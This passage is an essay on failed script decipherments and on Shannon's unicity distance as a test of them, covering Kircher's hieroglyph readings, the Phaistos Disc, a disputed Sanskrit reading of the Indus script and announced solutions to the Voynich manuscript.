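# Failed Decipherments and Confident Error Without Feedback

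## What a decipherment is and why a wrong one can go unchallenged

To decipher a script is to recover a way to read it after everyone has lost the ability. In the strict sense, a decipherment is a rule that turns the script's signs into a language and gives the same result when other people apply it. Andrew Robinson, in *Lost languages*, counts Egyptian hieroglyphs, Babylonian cuneiform, the Linear B tablets of Bronze Age Greece and the Maya glyphs among the scripts for which scholars have found such a rule. Over the centuries people have also announced a great many rules that do not work, and most of these people were sure they were right.

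Athanasius Kircher (1602–80), a German Jesuit in Rome, was as sure of his readings as any failed decipherer. In *Obeliscus Pamphilius* (1650) and *Oedipus Aegyptiacus* (1652–55), he translated hieroglyphic inscriptions into Latin, sign by sign, more than a thousand years after the last people who could read them had died. His translation of one cartouche, the oval ring that Egyptian scribes drew around a royal name, begins "the originator of all fecundity and vegetation is Osiris" (quoted in Umberto Eco, *The Search for the Perfect Language*, 1995). In the 1820s Jean-François Champollion, who deciphered the script, worked from Kircher's own drawing of the cartouche and found the name and titles of the Roman emperor Domitian. Kircher had spent pages on a lion in the cartouche, which he took for a divine being called Mophtha but which stands for the sound *l*.

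Kircher's translations of other obelisks were no better. Daniel Stolzenberg's *Athanasius Kircher and the Hieroglyphic Sphinx* (2013) includes Kircher's translation of an inscription that gives the names and titles of Ramesses II. The inscription takes a couple of dozen words in English, but Kircher's version takes about two hundred and describes the descent of Osiris through a series of worlds.

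Kircher's method kept him from noticing his errors. Jean Winand (2022), in *Athanasius Kircher et le déchiffrement des hiéroglyphes*, traces how he applied it to the Pamphilian obelisk, which now stands in Piazza Navona. Kircher first decided the theme of the whole monument, a threefold divine principle close to the Christian Trinity. He then divided the text into twenty-four blocks, six to a side, numbered the signs, gave each a symbolic sense drawn from his reading, and joined the senses into prose. In one block, the Egyptian text praises the emperor, who has filled the earth with food and whose name is higher than the vault of heaven. Kircher's translation describes a moon spirit opening the door of the world and gives instructions for making a statue in the shape of a looped cross. Part of this came from a figure of the sky goddess Nut stretched out above a smaller sign, which Kircher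 took for a person lying on an altar with the letters O and C below. He connected the letters with a Coptic abbreviation for "Lord" that he had misread, and explained their shapes as the sun and the moon. Elsewhere in the block he gave two different birds the same sense and split single signs in two. These errors led to no contradiction because he was only stringing sacred ideas together, with no grammar that a wrong reading could violate.

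### Scripts, languages and kinds of sign

Kircher's more basic mistake was to deny that hieroglyphs recorded the Egyptian language and to hold that they conveyed ideas directly. A script is a set of written signs, and a language is what people speak; one script can serve many languages, as Latin letters serve English, Turkish and Vietnamese. The sound or word that a decipherment assigns to a sign is its sign value. Kircher came close to finding one. He knew Coptic, the late form of Egyptian that Christians in Egypt wrote in a mostly Greek alphabet, and he matched the wavy-line hieroglyph with the Coptic word for water, *mou*. The match linked a picture, a meaning and a sound, but Kircher never followed it up, which Winand regrets.

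A reader of a text may be missing knowledge of its script, its language, or both. Someone who knows only the script can pronounce the text without understanding it. Etruscan is close to this case, because its alphabet comes from the Greek one but the language has hardly any recognisable relatives. The great successes of decipherment have come from the reverse case, where an unread script records a language scholars know. Egyptian survived in Coptic, and Linear B turned out to record Greek. Texts in an unknown script and an unknown language are the hardest, because a guess about the signs and a guess about the language can each be adjusted to save the other.

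Nobody can be certain in advance which problem an unread script poses. Michael Ventris, the English architect who deciphered Linear B in 1952, was still trying to read the tablets in a language related to Etruscan in the final months before his decipherment (Thomas Palaima, *Emmett L. Bennett, Jr., Michael G.F. Ventris, Alice E. Kober, Cryptanalysis, Decipherment*, 2017).

The kind of sign matters too, and the number of distinct signs in a script hints at it. In an alphabet a sign stands for a single sound, in a syllabary most signs stand for syllables such as "ka" or "po", and a logogram stands for a whole word. For a language with twelve consonants and five vowels, an alphabet needs 17 signs, while a syllabary with one sign for every consonant-vowel pair and each bare vowel needs 12 × 5 + 5 = 65. A script made of logograms needs hundreds or thousands. Real scripts mix the types. Egyptian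 scribes, for example, drew a mouth, *ro*, to write the sound *r*, but also used pictures for whole words.

The count is only a hint because a short text seldom contains every sign of its script. In a 1940 article, written at eighteen, Ventris considered the Phaistos Disc, a stamped clay disc from Crete with 45 different signs. Most of them occur several times, so he reasoned that the full set "can hardly have been much more than 60", which points to a syllabary. Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College whose analysis laid much of the groundwork for the decipherment of Linear B, replied in effect in 1948 that the size of the full set could not even be conjectured.

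Ventris also argued from the length of the sign groups on the Disc. He found that no groups had one sign and 8 per cent had two, whereas Arthur Evans, the excavator of Knossos, had earlier found that 20 per cent had one sign and 40 per cent had two. Their counts of the same Disc differed because Evans had assumed that some of its signs were ideograms, signs for ideas or whole words, and Ventris had not. The statistics therefore depended on a decision each had made before counting.

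### Where correction can come from

Feedback on a decipherment is evidence that reaches the claimant from outside the claim and would look different if the claim were wrong. The second condition is easy to overlook. When Kircher began work on the Pamphilian obelisk, pieces of it were missing, and he filled the gaps with the hieroglyphs he thought belonged there. The pieces later turned up, and by his own account they matched. But he had noticed that the inscriptions repeated from one side to another, so he could have filled the gaps without knowing what any sign meant. The match was evidence about the layout, but not about whether he was right to find Osiris in the text.

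A claimant can get feedback from the text itself if each sign keeps its value wherever it occurs. A sign that is "po" in one word must be "po" in every other, and a wrong value will give bad readings for some of them. Kober's work on Linear B made this test much stronger. She arranged signs in a grid, with signs that seemed to share a consonant in the same row and signs that seemed to share a vowel in the same column. If someone guesses that one sign is "pa", all the signs in its row must begin with *p*, all those in its column must end in *a*, and each of those signs occurs in other words. Ventris called this a "chain reaction" and said that it ruled out random guesses at isolated words and disproved other people's guesses.

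This kind of correction fails when there is too little text. The Disc has 241 impressions of its 45 signs, or about five per sign, so a wrong value for one sign has few other places to show up as an error. Elizabeth Barber, whose handbook *Archaeological Decipherment* appeared in 1974, concluded that this is too little for a claimant to prove a decipherment of the Disc and "not enough for anyone else to disprove it". (The unicity distance is the theoretical length at which only one reading of a given type still makes sense.) Correction also fails, however long the text, when the claimant lets the values vary. Kircher had plenty of inscriptions, but he let his symbols mean so many things that more text would not have exposed his errors.

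New evidence can test a decipherment in a way the old text cannot. In a new inscription, sign values worked out from earlier finds have to make sense again. A bilingual, an object that carries the same text in an unread script and a readable one, is an even better test. The Rosetta Stone, discovered in 1799 during Napoleon's campaign in Egypt, carries a priestly decree of 196 BC in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts. Decipherment started with proper names, as Horst Beinlich (2002) explains in *Athanasius Kircher und die Kenntnis vom Alten Ägypten*, because a name sounds much the same in both languages. A scholar who finds a name in the Greek can look for it in the Egyptian and attach sounds to its signs.

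A decipherment does not require a bilingual text. Svenja Bonmann, a historical linguist at the University of Cologne, says in DW's *7 mysterious languages that have yet to be deciphered* (2025) that some continuity with historical times is enough, such as the names of places, rulers or gods. For many scripts, though, neither has been found.

Kircher did have something like a bilingual text, so the idea that nothing before the 1820s could have shown him wrong needs qualifying. The Roman historian Ammianus Marcellinus had preserved part of a Greek translation of an obelisk's inscription by one Hermapion, which consists of the titles and praises of a King Ramesses. Winand judges that it was a solid enough starting point for a decipherment, and Kircher's mentor, the French scholar Nicolas-Claude Fabri de Peiresc, had urged its merits on him. Kircher examined it but judged it by his own theory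 and rejected it. He argued that obelisks held sacred mysteries and so could not hold the deeds of kings, and he could not see what Ramesses had to do with the oxen, arms and eagles on the stone. At most he allowed that Hermapion might have translated some other monument. Most scholars of the time also dismissed the passage, which they thought a crude forgery.

Other people are the remaining source of correction. For Robinson, the most useful criterion of a decipherment is that it gives consistent readings of new samples of the script, preferably when someone other than the decipherer applies it, to avoid bias. Trained Egyptologists read a given hieroglyphic inscription in much the same way. Kircher's method could not have produced such agreement, because he chose among a sign's many possible meanings by drawing on his own learning and the theme he had settled on.

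Opponents of a decipherment can also share its error. According to Stolzenberg, most scholars doubted that Kircher had found the key to the hieroglyphs, but the belief that hieroglyphs were symbols of sacred mysteries stayed dominant until at least the early eighteenth century, so the critics had no rival reading to offer. Kircher could also cite an Arabic author, Abenephius, who confirms his interpretations at the most delicate points. Winand remarks that Abenephius paraphrases Kircher's argument almost word for word, or the reverse, and leaves open whether the source is authentic. Kircher's secrecy about the manuscript troubled even Peiresc. A source that nobody else can examine provides no feedback, because its agreement would look the same whether the claim was right or wrong.

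### Translating a text and deciphering a script

Much of the confusion over such claims comes from treating a translation as a decipherment. In her 1948 survey of the Minoan scripts, Kober observed that the Phaistos Disc had long been "a favorite subject for articles" and that their writers had "translated" it several times. The quotation marks around "translated" are hers, and Palaima takes her to be separating translation from decipherment. A translation tells the reader what one text means, and it can be fluent and historically plausible without committing its maker to anything about the next text. A decipherment provides sign values and spelling rules, which other people can use to test whether it is wrong. Several incompatible translations of the Disc could therefore remain in print because none of them gave grounds for rejecting the others.

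By her death in 1950, Kober had correctly placed about twenty Linear B signs in her grid without publicly guessing the sound of any of them.

### Four unread cases

According to Marc Zender, an anthropologist at Tulane University whose remarks appear in Language Log's *Undeciphered writing systems* (2026), a decipherment depends on the type of script, enough surviving text in the script, a known or reconstructible language, knowledge of the culture, and some constraint such as a bilingual text. Four of the texts and scripts that people most often claim to have solved each lack at least one of these.

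The Voynich manuscript, now at Yale, is a book of unknown origin with 240 pages and about 38,000 words, on parchment that radiocarbon tests date to the early 1400s, according to Ancient Herald's *Medieval Voynich manuscript pages bound out of order* (2026). Despite the amount of text, nobody knows what language underlies it, and some readers, including rba in *Not Deciphering The Voynich Manuscript* (2026), think it has no meaning.

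The Phaistos Disc dates from around 1700 BC. Luigi Pernier's team found it on 3 July 1908 at the palace of Phaistos in southern Crete. Ancient Origins' *Was the Phaistos Disk Written in a Secret Script* reports that it is about 16 centimetres across. Its 241 impressions are the whole text, and no other inscription of its type is known. Kober thought it the least likely of the Minoan scripts to yield a clue unless more such inscriptions appeared.

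The Minoans of Crete wrote in Linear A from about 1800 to 1450 BC. Fewer Linear A inscriptions survive than Linear B ones, and many are inventories. According to AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), the two scripts share 60 syllable signs, so scholars can sound out much of Linear A, but they do not know the language.

Rongorongo comes from Easter Island, where people carved rows of birds, human figures and ornamental shapes into wood. Scholars still dispute when they did so. Only a few tablets remain, some of them damaged, and none has a parallel text in a readable script.

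## How much text it takes to prove a reading

Barber's verdict that the Phaistos Disc is too short to settle any reading rests on mathematics from cryptography. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, worked out how much of a secret message an eavesdropper has to intercept before only one solution remains. He called this length the unicity distance. An unread script resembles a secret message closely enough that decipherers have borrowed his formula, some to dismiss readings and some to defend their own.

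### Shannon's formula

One way to encrypt an English message is to replace each letter of the alphabet with another. The list of replacements is the key. There are 26! possible keys (26 × 25 × 24 and so on down to 1), or about 4 × 10^26. Doubling 1 about 88 times gives this number, so cryptographers say the uncertainty of the key, H(K), is about 88 bits.

The eavesdropper can hope to find the key because most strings of letters are not English. There are 26^N, or about 2^(4.7N), strings of N letters. By the usual estimate, English carries about 1.5 bits of information per letter, so only about 2^(1.5N) of those strings make sense. The difference, 4.7 − 1.5 = 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of English, D. A random string of N letters therefore has about a 2^(−3.2N) chance of being sensible English, and each extra letter makes that chance about nine times smaller.

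Now suppose the eavesdropper tries every key. A wrong key turns the message into what is in effect a random string. The average number of wrong keys that still give sensible English is the number of keys times the chance for each:

2^H(K) × 2^(−DN) = 2^(H(K) − DN)

For a message of 10 letters this is about 10^17 wrong keys, and for 20 letters about 20 million. It falls to one when DN equals H(K), so the unicity distance is

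U = H(K) / D

For the English cipher that is 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters.

Shannon assumed a lower redundancy, 0.7 decimal digits per letter, which is 2.33 bits. He also left out the part of the key for letters that a short message never uses, since that part has no effect on the message, and arrived at about 27 letters. This agreed with people's experience of solving such ciphers. With 30 letters there is nearly always one solution, and with 20 it is usually easy to find several.

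He also proposed a rule for judging alleged solutions. A solution that covers much more text than the unicity distance is trustworthy, and one that covers about as much or less is "highly suspicious". He gave two examples, the ciphers that some people find in Shakespeare and the "Roger Bacon" manuscript, now better known as the Voynich manuscript.

The formula is an approximation and can be far off. Lin (2024), in *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, took every passage of a given length from six English novels and counted how many an eavesdropper could identify for certain from the pattern of repeated letters alone. At 18 letters, the eavesdropper could identify 99.2 per cent of about 2.8 million passages. The formula gives a length ten letters longer because it counts keys, and many keys can give the same message. An 18-letter passage leaves at least eight letters of the alphabet unused, and those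 can be shuffled in at least 40,320 ways without changing the message. But Lin's eavesdropper had the six books, which contain far fewer passages than one could write in English, and a decipherer has no such list to check against.

### The length of the Phaistos Disc

Barber assumed that the script of the Phaistos Disc had 100 signs. A key for 100 signs has log2(100!) = 525 bits, and dividing that by Shannon's redundancy figure of 2.33 bits per letter gives the unicity distance she published, 225 signs. By Shannon's rule, a text barely longer than its unicity distance can't support any reading, and the Disc has only 241 impressions.

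Duhoux (2000), in *How Not to Decipher the Phaistos Disc*, disputed the 100 signs. Duhoux, a specialist in the Aegean scripts at Louvain, thought the true number was about 60, the limit that the young Ventris had suggested in 1940. He relied on a formula by Alan Mackay, who had estimated in *On the Type-Fount of the Phaistos Disc* (1964) that the maker of the Disc owned about ten stamps that do not appear on it. If a text has L signs in all and S different ones, Mackay's estimate of the full set is

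L² / (L − S) − L

For the Disc, L is 241 and S is 45, which gives 58,081 / 196 − 241, or about 55. The formula is easier to understand when rewritten as S × L / (L − S). This multiplies S, the number of different signs seen, by a factor that is close to 1 when signs recur often and grows as they recur less.

Duhoux tested Mackay's formula on the Cypriot syllabary, whose size is known. The Idalium tablet, a bronze inscription from Cyprus, has a stretch of 243 signs in that script, and nine of them occur only once, the same number as on the Disc. The formula predicts a syllabary of about 51 signs from this passage, but the true number is 56. Duhoux added the missing five to the formula's estimate of 55 for the Disc and got 60.

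One tablet is weak evidence for a correction. Duhoux also reports that a Linear B text as long as the Disc has 50 to 53 different signs, out of a syllabary of 89. From those counts, Mackay's formula gives a total of 63 to 68, more than 20 too few. So the figure of 60 holds if the Disc's script behaved like Cypriot, but the total could be nearer 80 if it behaved like Linear B. Both figures fall within the usual range for syllabaries, which *A Systematic Review of Computational Approaches to Deciphering Bronze Age Aegean* (Braović, Krstinić and colleagues, 2024) gives as 40 to 90 signs.

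With 60 different signs, the key has 272 bits. At 2.33 bits of redundancy per sign, the value that yields Barber's figure, the unicity distance drops from 225 signs to 117, half the length of the Disc. With 80 different signs, it would be 170. Duhoux was therefore right that Barber's conclusion depended heavily on her figure of 100 different signs.

But the figure of 2.33 bits applies to English letters. The Disc probably records syllables of an unknown language, and nobody can measure how redundant those are. At 3.2 bits of redundancy per sign, the text needed for a script of 60 signs would be 85 signs long, and for a language less redundant than English it would be longer than 117.

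### What free choices cost

These calculations assume that each sign has one value. Many readings of short texts are looser. A sign stands for *pa* in one word, *ba* in the next and *pha* in a third, or the reader supplies a consonant where the word needs one. These choices are the reading's degrees of freedom, and we can use the formula to calculate how much more text they require.

If each sign can take any of three values every time it occurs, a single key gives 3^N readings of a text of N signs instead of one. The number of false readings rises by the same factor, to 2^(H(K) − DN) × 3^N. This is equivalent to reducing the redundancy of each sign by log2(3), or about 1.6 bits. If the redundancy was 2.33 bits per sign, 0.74 bits remain, and the unicity distance for 60 signs rises from 117 to about 370, well past the length of the Disc. If it was 3.2 bits, the unicity distance rises only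 to about 170.

The calculation so far assumes that a fixed rule decides which three values go together, as when one sign covers *pa*, *ba* and *pha*. If the decipherer can pick any three syllables for each sign, the key grows from 272 bits to about 900. The Disc is too short to prove a reading in either case.

| Assumption about the Disc | Key in bits | U if D = 2.33 | U if D = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
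| 100 signs, one value each | 525 | 225 | 164 |
| 60 signs, one value each | 272 | 117 | 85 |
| 60 signs, three values each, grouped by rule | 272 | about 370 | about 170 |
| 60 signs, any three values each | about 900 | about 1,220 | about 560 |

Signs in real scripts can have more than one value. Linear B scribes wrote *pa* and *pha* with the same sign, but the script's decipherers had thousands of tablets to make up for the ambiguity. More text stops helping once the freedom in reading each sign equals the redundancy per sign. If the redundancy is 2.33 bits, this happens at about five values per sign. Kircher, who chose among many meanings for each hieroglyph, was far beyond that point.

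Trying several languages adds little, by comparison, to the amount of text needed. A claimant who tests 20 known languages and keeps the best result adds log2(20), or about 4.3 bits, to the key, and two more signs of text are enough to offset that. Shannon proved the general result that not knowing which of several languages a message is in can raise the remaining uncertainty by no more than the bits needed to name the language. A loose spelling rule weakens a proposed reading far more than trying one language after another, which critics often object to.

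A short text can prove a reading only if the claimant knows the language well enough to say what makes sense in it. Shannon assumed an eavesdropper who knows the language of the message and the kind of cipher. He thought uncertainty about the cipher was easy to handle by counting the choice among known types as part of the key, but that requires a list of the types. Braović and colleagues note that neither the language of the Phaistos Disc nor the value of most of its signs is known. If that language has left no other trace, nobody can calculate D, the redundancy term in Shannon's formula.

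Barber applied the same reasoning to Linear A in a comment that became Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023). She wrote that the finds since 1974 have not added enough text to prove a decipherment if the language is unrelated to any known one, and that there is barely enough if it has known relatives.

The solution of a cipher by the Zodiac killer shows how much depends on these assumptions. The killer, who murdered several people in California in the late 1960s, sent the press a cipher of 340 characters. *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* (2024) gives the mathematician Joachim von zur Gathen's estimate that its unicity distance is at most 152, so the text is a little over twice as long as it needs to be. The Disc has almost the same margin with 60 signs. But the Zodiac solution had support beyond the unicity estimate. The solvers were reading English, and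 their solution mentions events of the time that involved the killer. It also has no forced words, and the rearrangement of letters it requires is methodical.

People who defend a reading of the Disc have used the formula without such help. In *About the Shannon's Formula*, posted on the discussion network Usenet, grapheus (2004), a supporter of Jean Faucounau's Greek reading, argued that anyone with a text far longer than the unicity distance can check a solution from internal evidence. Dik Winter, of the Dutch mathematics institute CWI, replied that such a check holds only for the assumed language and type of code, because a different combination might also give a sensible text.

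### A Sanskrit reading of the Indus script

The most ambitious use of the formula so far has been on the Indus script. The Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley, in what is now Pakistan and north-west India, left several thousand inscriptions, mostly on seals and tablets. A typical inscription has fewer than five signs. No bilingual text is known, and some scholars doubt that the signs are writing. In January 2025 the government of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu offered a million dollars for a decipherment.

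In *A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script* (2024), Bharath Rao, a computer engineer who writes as Yajnadevam, announced that the inscriptions are in Sanskrit and that he can read every one. Others, including the author of a reading announced in 2026, read them as Tamil. Rao treats the whole corpus as one cryptogram. He starts with short inscriptions that repeat a sign and searches a Sanskrit dictionary for words with the same pattern. In English, for example, a three-letter word that begins with a double letter is almost certainly *eel*. Each inscription narrows the possible values of its signs, and the signs he has solved help narrow the next.

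Yajnadevam makes a good criticism of earlier readings. Asko Parpola, a Finnish scholar of the script, took one sign to mean bangles and another to mean a hearth. "Hearth bangles" makes no sense, so where the two signs occur together, according to Yajnadevam, Parpola gave the pair a new meaning, "pregnancy bangles". If every new combination can be given a new meaning, the key grows as fast as the text, and no amount of text will exceed the unicity distance.

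Yajnadevam calculates the unicity distance, U, for his own reading. Each of N signs can take any of p sounds, so there are p^N keys. He puts the redundancy at 70 per cent of the maximum, which is log2(p) bits per sign, so p cancels out and U = N / 0.7. The standard list has 417 signs. He subtracts 124 that he reads as combinations of simpler signs and adds 37 because some signs cover several sounds. This makes N 330 and U about 471 signs. The 50 longest inscriptions have ten or more signs each, so together they exceed that length.

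The weak point is the 37. Yajnadevam lets one sign stand for both plain and aspirated consonants, for example, and pools the different *s* sounds of Sanskrit. He counts this freedom as a few extra signs in the key, but a choice that recurs each time a sign appears has to be subtracted from the redundancy, as the three-value case for the Disc showed. With Yajnadevam's 48 sounds, the redundancy is 3.9 bits per sign. If every sign had two readings, the distance would be about 630 signs, and with four readings it would be about 965.

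His corpus is much longer than that, perhaps 20,000 signs, so the correction would not be fatal if there were no further freedom. In *How to fail at Philology*, a pseudonymous critic, Ugraśravas, found one sequence that the key allows to be read in 96 ways. Judging by its readings, the sequence has two signs, which would mean 3.3 bits of freedom per sign and leave only 0.6 of the 3.9. Those two signs are among those that allow the most readings, so an average sign would lose less. Ugraśravas points out that Shannon assumed each key gives back exactly one message.

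Critics also doubt that the 70 per cent redundancy figure applies, because it is for real Sanskrit. According to Ugraśravas, Yajnadevam matched his strings against a dictionary of word stems, which Sanskrit grammar does not allow in a sentence without endings. Nehrdich (2025), in *Most recent iteration of the same claim*, ran the readings through a program that looks for a valid grammatical structure in Sanskrit sentences. It failed on fewer than 10 per cent of passages from genuine Sanskrit texts, but on Yajnadevam's readings it failed about as often as on random German, and more often than on Latin. Nehrdich, who works on computer analysis of Sanskrit and had no theory of the Indus script to defend, did the test in an evening and called it a rough indication.

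Yajnadevam had told Ugraśravas to try the method on the United States Constitution if it could read anything as Sanskrit, and in July 2025 he did. Yajnadevam's website states that sign values from a dream would be good enough if they read the corpus past the unicity distance, so Ugraśravas announced in *Pāṇini Protocol* that Thomas Jefferson had revealed the key to him in a dream. The key gives each Latin letter a group of Sanskrit sounds, much like the groups in the Indus reading. The letter T, for example, can be any of four sounds.

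Yajnadevam's published formula set the threshold for this key at 45 letters. Ugraśravas writes in *Unicity Distance History* that after he passed it, a follower of Yajnadevam produced a new formula that counted the possible keys properly. The new threshold was 340 or 475 letters, depending on how one counted the signs, and within a week Ugraśravas had "translated" 508.

The result is a parody, and it only narrowly clears the higher threshold. Yajnadevam answered that the calculation was wrong and that the true distance was perhaps much larger than the Constitution. Ugraśravas also records in *The Pāṇini Protocol* that Yajnadevam said on 14 July that he had recently come to understand better how to compute it and that a full calculation would follow. In both replies, Yajnadevam concedes that the formula in the 2024 paper, which produced the figure of 471, does not work for keys of this kind.

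In August 2026, Raghavendra published a harder test of the method in *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*. The test uses an invented system of seal emblems, in which signs stand for things like gods, guilds and goods, and none has a sound. A program composed 3,000 inscriptions in this system, containing 13,717 signs of 419 kinds. By Yajnadevam's formula, the threshold for such a corpus is about 600 signs, so this one is more than 20 times as long as required.

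Raghavendra rebuilt Yajnadevam's dictionary search and used it to look for a key in English, Sanskrit and Tamil. This took some guesswork, because Yajnadevam's public code covers only 32 sign headings and leaves out much of the procedure. The best English key split 83 per cent of the inscriptions completely into dictionary words, compared with 88 per cent for Sanskrit and 68 per cent for Tamil. On inscriptions that the search had not used, English did better than Sanskrit, with the scores falling to 74 per cent for English, 61 per cent for Sanskrit and 44 per cent for Tamil.

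Raghavendra then allowed Sanskrit the kinds of freedom Yajnadevam uses, such as pooled sounds and optional vowels, and the score on fresh inscriptions rose to 93 per cent. But random keys could now read 28 per cent of the inscriptions, up from 6 per cent under the strict rules. Raghavendra also repeated the search on six resampled versions of the corpus. Each of the six resulting keys could read more than 93 per cent of the corpus, but they agreed on only 9 per cent of the sign values.

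## A century of announced solutions to the Voynich manuscript

Athanasius Kircher, who confidently translated Egyptian obelisks, did not claim to read the Voynich manuscript. Georg Baresch, an alchemist in Prague who owned the book, sent him samples of the writing. voynich.nu's *History of research of the Voynich MS* summarizes a letter of 12 March 1639 in which Kircher reported that he had failed to translate them but still hoped to succeed. The book reached him in 1665 and stayed with the Jesuits until the dealer Wilfrid Voynich bought it in 1912. Since 1921, many others have been less cautious than Kircher and have claimed to read it.

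### The book and its text

In 2009 a laboratory at the University of Arizona radiocarbon-dated four leaves from different parts of the manuscript. The four results agreed to within measurement error, and together they date the parchment to between 1404 and 1438 with 95 per cent probability, according to voynich.nu's *The Radio-Carbon Dating of the Voynich MS*. The method dates the death of the animals, so the text could have been written later but not earlier. The manuscript therefore cannot be in the hand of Roger Bacon, the thirteenth-century English friar whom Voynich believed to be its author.

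The script has 25 to 30 signs and occurs in no other document. The text is also oddly regular. In *A Glyph Is Not a Letter, a Token Is Not a Word*, Rozanova and Temerev (2026) measured how well one sign predicts the next. In Latin, Italian and English prose, knowing one letter leaves the equivalent of about 11 equally likely choices for the next. In the Voynich text, the figure is 6.5. Replacing each letter of ordinary prose in one of those languages with its own sign would keep the figure at about 11, because the substitution doesn't change how well one letter predicts the next.

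Taken singly, the manuscript's words look like a normal vocabulary, with 7,022 different forms among the 32,747 words that Rozanova and Temerev counted. But each word depends very little on the one before it. In the prose they used for comparison, knowing one word removes between 2 and 10 per cent of the uncertainty about the next, while in the Voynich text it removes 0.8 per cent. The last sign of a word, however, affects the first sign of the next word more strongly than in any of that prose. These results don't show that the text is meaningless, since a cipher that uses several signs for each letter could produce some of them, and so could heavy abbreviation. But anyone who reads the text as plain prose in a new alphabet has to explain them.

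### Newbold's microscopic shorthand

William Newbold, a professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, announced the first celebrated solution in April 1921. He told audiences in Philadelphia that Roger Bacon had written the book and recorded in it what he saw through a microscope and a telescope, centuries before anyone else is known to have had either.

Newbold read the strokes of the visible signs rather than the signs themselves. Under magnification, he believed, each stroke consisted of many tiny shorthand characters, up to thirty in a single sign. He turned these into letters and took the letters in overlapping pairs, each standing for one letter of the hidden message. For example, the pairs *or, ri, it, tu, ur* spell *unius*. He then rearranged the resulting letters until they made Latin.

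John Manly, an English professor at Chicago and an army codebreaker in the First World War, refuted this system in *Roger Bacon and the Voynich MS* (1931). Most letter pairs could stand for several letters, and *af* could stand for any of ten. Newbold had also cut the alphabet from 22 letters to 11 by treating similar sounds as the same, so one string could be read as *god*, *got*, *gut*, *cod*, *cud*, *cot* or *cut*. Worst of all, he allowed himself to rearrange letters within sections of 55 or 110.

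Fifty-five letters of ordinary Latin can be arranged in roughly 2^180 different orders, which gives the decipherer about 3.3 bits of freedom per letter. That matches the redundancy of English, and Latin is unlikely to have much more. By the formula for unicity distance, Newbold's rearranging of letters therefore made a proof impossible at any length of text, even before he chose among the values of a pair.

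Manly gave two examples. A devout anagrammatist, Lucas de Vriese, had produced 3,100 prose anagrams from the 31 letters that open the Hail Mary. The army cryptographer William Friedman worked for about fifteen minutes on a sequence of letters from Newbold's book and got a message beginning "Paris is lured into loving vestals", with the rest to be "furnished upon request".

Most of Newbold's readings came from ordinary Latin texts, in which he thought Bacon had hidden messages by a related method, so Manly could test them. Newbold had found a satisfactory message in a string of letters from a gunpowder recipe, but the string appears in no surviving manuscript and seems to be an error introduced in the 1542 printed edition. He had found nearly 500 letters of Bacon's secret writing in a passage that names a different author. He had also deciphered one chapter about alchemy three times, and each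 time he got a story of fighting at Oxford in different wording, with "the power of the knights" in one version and "the power of the lords" in another.

Another test involved a Vatican Library document with groups of letters that Newbold had called meaningless. Manly saw that they were Latin words in a simple cipher that replaced the vowels and a few consonants. His key turned the groups into words such as *aquam* and *distillat*, which suit the alchemical text around them. Newbold had misread many of the letters and still obtained a message from them.

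The tiny shorthand did not exist either. Manly and several specialists in old handwriting thought Newbold had been looking at thick ink that had cracked as it dried on rough parchment. Newbold admitted that he often found it "impossible to read the same text twice in exactly the same way".

Newbold knew that so loose a system needed outside support, which he said would take "a series of unknown but verifiable facts". He thought he had some. He believed that one drawing showed the spiral of the Andromeda nebula and that the text beside it mentioned a spiral in the sky. But according to voynich.nu's history, the spiral is visible only through modern telescopes, and astronomers first saw it not long before Newbold's time, so Bacon could not have known about it, though Newbold could.

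Manly had been "romantically interested in Roger Bacon" himself and wanted the claim to be true, but as he worked through the system he changed his mind and wrote to Newbold several times with his reasons. Newbold nevertheless kept working on his decipherment until he died in 1926. A friend published his work in 1928, and the French philosopher Étienne Gilson accepted the results even though the method bewildered him. Manly concluded that the messages were the "subconscious creation of Professor Newbold's own enthusiasm and ingenuity".

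In the 1940s, Leonell Strong, a cancer researcher, worked from the manuscript pages reproduced in Newbold's book and announced that the text used a cipher with several alphabets. In one of the letters collected as *strong letters*, he admits that he lacks the complete set of alphabets but says he has "enough to convince me that I am on the right track".

### Plant names, Hebrew anagrams and Latin abbreviations

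Stephen Bax, a professor of applied linguistics in England, made a much smaller claim in 2014. His paper *A proposed partial decoding of the Voynich script* offered readings of about ten words. Like the decipherers of Egyptian, he began with names. He picked drawings he thought he could identify, such as a plant or a group of stars, looked for a nearby word that might be the name, and compared it with names in several languages to assign sounds to the signs.

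Bax had no bilingual text to tell him which names to look for. He had only the drawings, and botanists disagree about those. Theodor Holm identified sixteen of the plants, all of them European, while Hugh O'Neill recognised a sunflower and a capsicum, which would mean that the artist had seen plants from America. Bax could choose the plant, the word on the page and the language of the name, and ten words are too few to expose a wrong choice. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Decoding the Voynich Manuscript* (2014) relays the verdict of Nick Pelling, a long-standing student of the book, who could not think of one piece of evidence in Bax's argument that he would call "a sound starting point". On his own site, Cipher Mysteries, Pelling objects more broadly that nothing in the statistics supports the idea of an obscure language simply written down. Rozanova and Temerev's figures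 support his objection for Latin, Italian and English, though an unknown language might behave differently.

In 2016, Bradley Hauer and Greg Kondrak, computer scientists at the University of Alberta, used an algorithm to choose a language for the manuscript. They supposed that the scribe had left out the vowels and put the remaining letters of each word in alphabetical order. Zachos (2018), in *Did Codebreakers Crack This Mysterious Medieval Manuscript?*, reports that they tested the program on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 380 languages, and it matched 97 per cent of the scrambled words. They then ran it on the first ten pages of the manuscript. It selected Hebrew, matching 80 per cent of the words.

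The 97 per cent shows that the program can unscramble text that was scrambled in this way, but not that the scribe scrambled the manuscript. A scheme of this kind also makes chance matches easy. In English, the consonants *p*, *r* and *t* in any order, with any vowels, can make *part*, *port*, *trap*, *trip*, *troop*, *pirate*, *tapir* and *uproot*. Chance matches are especially easy in Hebrew, which builds most of its words on three consonants. Its 22 letters make 10,648 three-letter strings, but only 2,024 combinations if order is ignored.

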